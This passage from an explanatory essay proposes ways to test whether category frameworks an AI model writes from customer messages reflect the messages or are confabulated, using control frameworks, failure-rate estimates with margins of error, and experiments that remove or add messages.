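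### Finding the real rates

Nobody seems to have published these failure rates, but the company could estimate them. For the rate among confabulated frameworks, it can test frameworks that can't reflect real patterns in the messages. These would include control frameworks built from random groups and frameworks from sessions where the model was given no messages. The company should report results for the two kinds separately, because stock categories written without any messages will probably pass more often than categories based on random groups.

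For sound frameworks, the company can use established codebooks that people already apply well. It can also use frameworks that a model wrote after correctly finding groups that employees had planted in a set of messages. The company chooses a pass mark in advance, such as an alpha of 0.67 between runs, and uses the same test and pass mark for every framework.

Estimating how strongly failure indicates confabulation would take a lot of frameworks. If 18 of 30 confabulated frameworks and 6 of 30 sound ones failed, the failure rates would be 60% and 20%, with margins of error of about 18 and 14 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, a failure could raise a 50% probability that a framework was confabulated to anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

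The estimates could also understate how often sound frameworks fail. Planted messages are usually clearer than real ones, and established codebooks have survived partly because people could apply them. Understating the failure rate would make a failure look like stronger evidence of confabulation than it is.

The company can get more direct evidence of where the framework came from by changing the messages and seeing whether the framework changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the same idea for explanations. A model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers a question about it. The researchers insert the word "secretly", see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation discloses the word's influence.

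The company could remove every message that mentions money from the old batch, then ask ten fresh sessions for a framework using the reduced batch and another ten using the full batch. It needs several sessions per batch because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. If "price" appears in all ten frameworks from the full batch but only one from the reduced batch, the category depends on the removed messages. If it also appears in nine of the ten from the reduced batch, the model didn't need those messages to produce it.

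Adding messages tests the opposite possibility, that the model overlooks reasons that are in the batch. The company could add 30 messages from customers who left because the app interfered with their hearing aids. A model that reads the batch properly should give these messages a category or at least mention them, while one that relies on stock reasons for leaving might put them under "friction" without comment.

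A category that remains after its messages are removed may still describe the original batch well. Many customers probably did leave over price. The model could have been right about them just as the women were right about their ratings of intelligence, by giving an answer an outsider could have guessed.
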